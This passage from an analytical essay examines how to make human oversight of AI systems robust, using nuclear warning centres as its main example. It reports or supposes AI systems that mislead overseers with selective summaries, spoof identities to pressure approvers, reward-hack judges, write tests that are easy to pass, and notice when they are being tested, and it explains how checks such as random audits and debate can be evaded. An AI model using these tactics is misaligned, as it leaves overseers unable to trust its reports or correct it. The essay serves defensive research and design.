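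Still, nearly everyone wanted a human to make nuclear decisions, while many doubted that operators could correct an AI system that went beyond its limits. These views are compatible, since a person might want a human to decide because machines are unreliable, because only a human can take responsibility, or because a poor safeguard is better than none. The results make it less likely that the policies are vague simply because practitioners have complete faith in human oversight. They suggest that practitioners agree on the principle of human oversight but not yet on what would make it work.

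In a foreword to the survey report, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, write that policy has kept AI away from nuclear launch decisions while AI has entered the systems for sensing, warning and decision support. They call this a distinction to watch closely. The Senate committee drew the same distinction in July. An AI adviser that misled its overseers would be working in decision support, where AI is permitted.

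Respondents also worried that the government lacks the expertise to check its suppliers' claims, which creates another form of dependence. An officer who distrusts a system's report might consult its test record. But if the company that sells the system designed the tests and reported the results, the record gives the officer little independent evidence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for models from several suppliers, which could help if agencies use the models to check one another.

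Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in *War on the Rocks* in 2024 that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. They proposed a different kind of standard, modeled on civil nuclear safety. Regulators of power stations can limit the probability of an accident and judge the whole installation by that limit, instead of only prescribing particular equipment. For nuclear weapons, states would similarly judge the people and machines together by the probability of an accidental launch.

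Calculating how often a person will accept a false warning would make it much harder to ignore where that person's information comes from, because the calculation needs a figure for how often the person catches one. Suppose a system produces one false warning of attack every ten years. If officers' errors are unrelated to how the warning arose, and they accept one false warning in 1,000, they will accept one about every 10,000 years. But if the system produces the false warnings that officers find hardest to reject, and officers with the same training and authority accept half of them, they will accept one about every 20 years.

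A numerical limit would also create new problems. Safety engineers at power stations have failure records for pumps and valves, but there are very few real false alarms from which to estimate how a nuclear duty officer would react to an AI system. States would also be reluctant to show one another the evidence.

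## Ways to make the overseer less dependent on the system

Two officers with the same training and authority can differ greatly in how many false warnings they accept. Much of the difference depends on what they can consult besides the system and how well the system predicts their checks. An organisation can change both, as well as what the system gains by misleading people and who else examines its work. Each of these changes weakens a different premise of the argument against approval, but most of them fail if a single AI system contributes to everything the officer sees.

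### Sensors that make different mistakes

A system can change the officer's verdict only if it influences enough of the evidence. American missile warning limits the influence of any one instrument by comparing readings from sensors that work on different physical principles, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars detect the missile some minutes later. The comparison helps because the two kinds of sensor make different mistakes. Sunlight on clouds caused the satellites' false alarm in Petrov's case, but it would not have produced a radar echo. In 1960, signals from a new American radar in Greenland bounced off the rising moon and its computer reported a missile attack, but an infrared sensor would have detected no rocket exhaust.

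This protection is lost once a single computer combines the data. In November 1979, exercise data got into the live computers of the North American Air Defense Command, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a missile. They could do this because the fault was in the computers and the sensors' own readings were still available.

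The duty officer at the warning centre has one display of sensor data that doesn't pass through the AI system. If the centre later lets the system clean up that data and transcribe calls from field stations, the officer will still see several channels, but the system could make them all falsely show that nothing is happening. Leaving one channel unprocessed avoids this, but raw data takes longer to read, and officers need practice to interpret it.

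A separate channel must also be hard to fake. The threat model that Ditz and colleagues apply to human oversight includes spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone else. The AI agent that invented several identities in July 2026 to press a software maintainer for approval was spoofing. An officer who gets a reassuring message from a field station therefore needs a way to confirm that a person at the station sent it.

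### What a second person protects against

American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. This two-person rule protects against an individual who is malicious, under threat or mistaken. Ditz and colleagues consider coercion, bribery and disgruntled employees especially important threats to human oversight, so the rule is useful at approval gates too.

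A two-person rule does not protect against a false warning. Two missile officers who receive a valid launch order must both act to launch, but neither has to judge whether the attack that prompted the order is real. The rule also does not help if two officers at the warning centre rely on the same misleading summary.

The centre could make better use of the second officer by dividing the evidence. One officer would read the system's summary, while the other would see only the raw sensor display and talk to field stations, and an alert would end only if both agreed. A misleading summary could then persuade only one of them. The centre would need another trained officer and someone to settle disagreements. The arrangement also fails if the same AI system transcribes the calls and draws the display.

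### Questions the system cannot foresee

Intelligence services have long relied on sources who may be lying and who know what their handlers hope to hear. As one safeguard, they grade the source and the report separately. NATO countries use a scheme that rates the source's reliability from A to F and the report's credibility from 1 to 6, so a long record of accuracy doesn't make an implausible report credible. Services also look for confirmation from people unconnected with the source, and ask the source questions whose answers they already know.

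Comparing sources can mislead an overseer when one party controls them all. During the Second World War, German intelligence had several agents in Britain whose reports supported one another, but the British Security Service controlled practically all of them. One agent, Juan Pujol, reported on behalf of 27 fictitious informants. After the Normandy landings, he told the Germans that the landings were a diversion, and they kept strong forces near Calais to meet an attack that never came. Analysts who compared one agent's account with another's became more confident without learning anything. An officer who compares three AI-written summaries of three field stations is in much the same position.

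Questions with known answers are more promising. The centre could have a field station report a staged event and see how the system ranks and describes it. This works only if the system can't tell staged events from real ones, and GPT-6 Astra often considered the possibility that it was being tested.

Officers can also make themselves harder to predict by choosing at random which reports to check. Suppose that 20 field stations report to the centre, and the system needs to hide what one of them sees. If the officer always telephones the same two stations, a system that has learned this habit will hide only what the other 18 report. If the officer draws two stations by lot, the chance of calling the station whose report is hidden is 10 percent, whatever the system has learned. Over 20 separate attempts at concealment, the officer has an 88 percent chance of calling the affected station at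 least once. But if the system needs to succeed only once, its first attempt has a 90 percent chance of escaping the check.

### Two AI systems that argue

An overseer may have enough evidence but need help in finding and weighing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that AI systems could provide this help by arguing against each other:

1. Two systems receive the same question.
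2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which system said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether that last point is right, rather than compare every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, systems trained through debate should learn to answer honestly, and developers could then use their answers without holding a debate each time.

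A debate can reduce a large question to a small one. For example, a system might claim that exactly three of the night's 1,024 reports mention unusual activity, while its opponent says there are more. The system must state how many of the three are in each half of the pile, and the opponent picks a half whose count it disputes. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds only one report is left, which the officer can read. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. They show that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

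The officer has to read the real report, though. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Debate can therefore reduce how much original evidence an overseer has to read, but it can't replace it.

Early tests supported this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a science-fiction story and had them argue over a question about it. The judges couldn't see the story, but a tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine.

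| Judges | No help | One adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also generated several arguments at a time and used the most persuasive one. This made the model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore help the judge when both sides do it and the quotations are genuine, even though it is dangerous at an ordinary approval gate.

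Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a narrower benefit from debate. Across nine tasks with models as judges, debate always beat a single adviser assigned a side at random. It clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When a single adviser chose its own side, the judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so the judge's approval was no evidence that the adviser was right. Judges in debates were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

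### Newer theory and tests of debate

One weakness of debate is that an opponent may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest system can split its claim into many parts, only one of them false, so that neither system can identify the false one.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) penalise fragile arguments. Suppose a system claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that the conclusion holds if most of the 99 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support it, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. Eleven independent picks would find at least one about 96 percent of the time. If the system claims that only 50 papers support the conclusion,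 a single error would overturn it, and the opponent can win by pointing this out. Li and colleagues prove that, on questions that can be divided into sufficiently robust parts, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. They also prove that any method needing substantially fewer checks must assume more about how people judge.

Unfortunately, a single exception is usually enough to make an all-clear false. To refute "No field station sees any activity", an opponent who doesn't know which station sees some would have to check them all.

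The theory also assumes that people judge the final, simple question correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this among its key assumptions, and it is the one that persuasion threatens. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in experiments with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy with a single adviser did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

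The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The people who read debates happened to start below 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, so some of their gain may be regression to the mean. They also finished only nine points ahead of those with a single adviser. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, but an officer who is wrong about a third of the time is still a poor safeguard. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that fall could have been due to chance.

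Those experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. With no critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they also trained the same model as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent.

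In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this, but may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think that critics trained without such limits will probably learn to exploit the judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that two capable systems might also cooperate against the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater by using interactive proofs, in which a single system has to answer a checker's questions about its work. The checker needs human judgment on only a small part of a long computation.

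### A second AI that warns the overseer

A second model can also advise the overseer without arguing for its own answer. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked with an AI model while choosing a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy, and while deciding which files a coding assistant could access. In two of the four conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. In half of the experiment's conditions, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and could send the person private warnings, but it couldn't block anything.

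The persuading model succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden reduced the success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios, but in hiring the reduction was only 19 points and not statistically significant. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advice. When the model was helpful, they made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often, partly because the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates as manipulation.

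The earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them unsafe, illustrates what this trade-off could mean for approval. If an officer approves 95 percent of the safe proposals and 65.4 percent of the unsafe ones, about 7.1 percent of approved proposals are unsafe. If a warden lowers both approval rates by as much as in the study, that share falls to 3.8 percent, but the officer refuses about 77 more safe proposals.

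The warden, the model advising the person, was older and weaker than the persuader. In simulations where another model took the person's place, wardens as weak as the model they protected reduced the persuader's success rate from 34.7 to 13.5 percent, and wardens as strong as the persuader reduced it to 10.8 percent. An overseer may therefore not need an adviser as capable as the system under review.

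But the persuader was following instructions and had not been trained against the warden. If developers rewarded a system for approvals obtained while a warden was monitoring it, training could favour tactics the warden missed. The warden also had access only to the conversation. It could detect pressure or a suspicious argument, but at the warning centre it could not detect that a calm, well-written summary left out the only important report. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether people benefited from the warden's advice or just from being put on guard.

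### When the second AI makes the same mistakes

In the human experiment, the persuader and the warden were both Gemini models from Google. If both models rate the same bad arguments as sound, the warden is unlikely to warn anyone about them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend continues, a second AI will become less useful as a check while people come to depend on it more.

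Consulting more copies of the same model adds very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2 percent of the time. Models from different companies aren't independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

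These correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about hard questions, which many models get wrong even if they share no particular flaw. An officer deciding whether to buy a second model needs to know whether it catches the first one's errors, and a raw correlation doesn't show that.

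Still, mixing models is only a partial solution. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of models from different families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. But mixing can improve how the models influence one another. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. In the wardens study's simulations, every warden tested, from seven model families, made the persuaders less successful.

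At the warning centre, the second model would need different evidence as well as a different developer, because two unrelated models that read the same selection of reports will both miss whatever that selection leaves out.

### Training that gives less reason to mislead

The remedies so far make it harder for a system to win approval it doesn't deserve. Developers can also try to train systems that are less inclined to seek it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If r is the reward at each step, training favours actions that increase

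r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

A system can therefore learn to do something at the first step that makes its overseer easier to win over at the third. *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives each action only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Whatever the action later leads to has no effect on its reward. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

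The truthful briefing about long alerts lost the system one point but made the officer lenient enough to approve a recommendation worth five. Ordinary training would credit the briefing with four points overall. Under MONA, a supervisor would judge the briefing without knowing what the officer later approved. If the supervisor saw no benefit in it, the briefing would score −1, and training would discourage it.

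The paper tests the method in three simplified settings. In one, an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees the first one go in. Ordinary training produces an agent that blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in more. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box, as the designers intended. In another setting, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training teaches it to write tests that are easy to pass, and MONA prevents this. Both tasks were small, and the researchers could see the trick in each. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how it would perform on a large system.

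The drawback is that such a system can't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in which it played a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. If training had rewarded only moves that experts approved of in advance, the program would have been unlikely to learn it.

MONA prevents tricks that need several steps, but the system can still win approval in a single step with a misleading summary. The MONA paper argues that this trade-off is worthwhile because single-step tricks are easier to deal with. At the warning centre, that will be true only if whoever rates the summaries can compare them with the original reports.

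### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes internally, so they don't have to rely only on what it writes for a reader. One common method is to train a probe, a small program that learns which internal patterns accompany true and false statements and then looks for them in new cases. In the thought experiment about the vault, a successful probe could reveal that the AI represented the diamond as gone while the camera showed it in place.

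Researchers can also change the patterns inside a model and observe the effect, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Watching the model's ordinary behaviour in tests would not have revealed how much that awareness mattered.

Probes share a weakness with the overseers they are meant to help, because researchers train them on cases where people know the truth and can't be sure that the same patterns mean the same thing where people don't. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a detection method that had worked on a deliberately sabotaged model failed on their own.

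Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to read it for signs of misbehaviour. This can reveal what a final report leaves out, such as a doubt about a sensor or a plan to get around a check. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) asks for evidence that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and separate evidence that it is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are worried about. Both are needed because a faithful account could be too technical for anyone to follow, while an unfaithful one could still be monitorable if it contained some telltale sign whenever the model misbehaved.

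The paper's test, which concerned security flaws in computer code, included two precautions that could also be used in approval gates. A person with experience of security analysis judged the models' responses without seeing the monitor's verdict, and could answer "uncertain" when the material did not support a reliable judgment. A duty officer who can only choose "approve" or "refuse" can't report that the evidence is insufficient.

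Developers can't assume that a model's reasoning will stay readable. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model it released in September 2026, is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which weakens one means of checking the model. Developers need to retest a monitor on each new model, using cases where the testers already know what the model did. Training can also make reasoning less useful for oversight. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to misbehave less, or it may only learn to produce reasoning that the monitor doesn't object to.

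Neither method gives much direct help to an officer with a few minutes to decide. The officer can't inspect a model's internal patterns or read pages of reasoning, and would see at most a warning that somebody else had designed. That warning would be independent evidence only if the system under review had no part in producing it.

### What outside evaluators can know

The argument's last premise is that nobody else corrects the overseer in time. Outside evaluators can make a timely correction more likely, although they usually know far less than the developer's staff about how a model was built. Staff can read its training records and test it for months, whereas Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

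Outsiders can have a test that the developer has never seen. When developers use a test to choose between versions of a model, they gradually select for good scores on it, just as the warning centre's supplier selected for summaries that officers approved. They then can't tell from the score alone how much the model has really improved. An outside evaluator can measure the real improvement by keeping a set of cases secret and using it sparingly.

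Evaluators who test models from several companies can also learn whether those models fail on the same cases. A developer can study its own model in depth but usually has only a customer's access to its rivals' models. An agency needs this comparison if it wants to use one company's model to check another's.

Government evaluators may also have classified information. Someone who knows how past warnings turned out, including those that never became public, can tell whether a plausible summary is true. The developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see the records of those warnings, however well they understand the model.

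Evaluators' independence from the developer's management also matters, but it mainly affects what they are free to report. If the developer chooses which version they test and which logs they read, they are in a similar position to the duty officer. They can improve it by drawing their own sample from the complete logs and checking that the model they tested is the one in use. But an evaluation can't stop an officer from approving a bad recommendation months later. Preventing that requires someone who monitors the system while it is in use, has their own evidence, and can delay the action.
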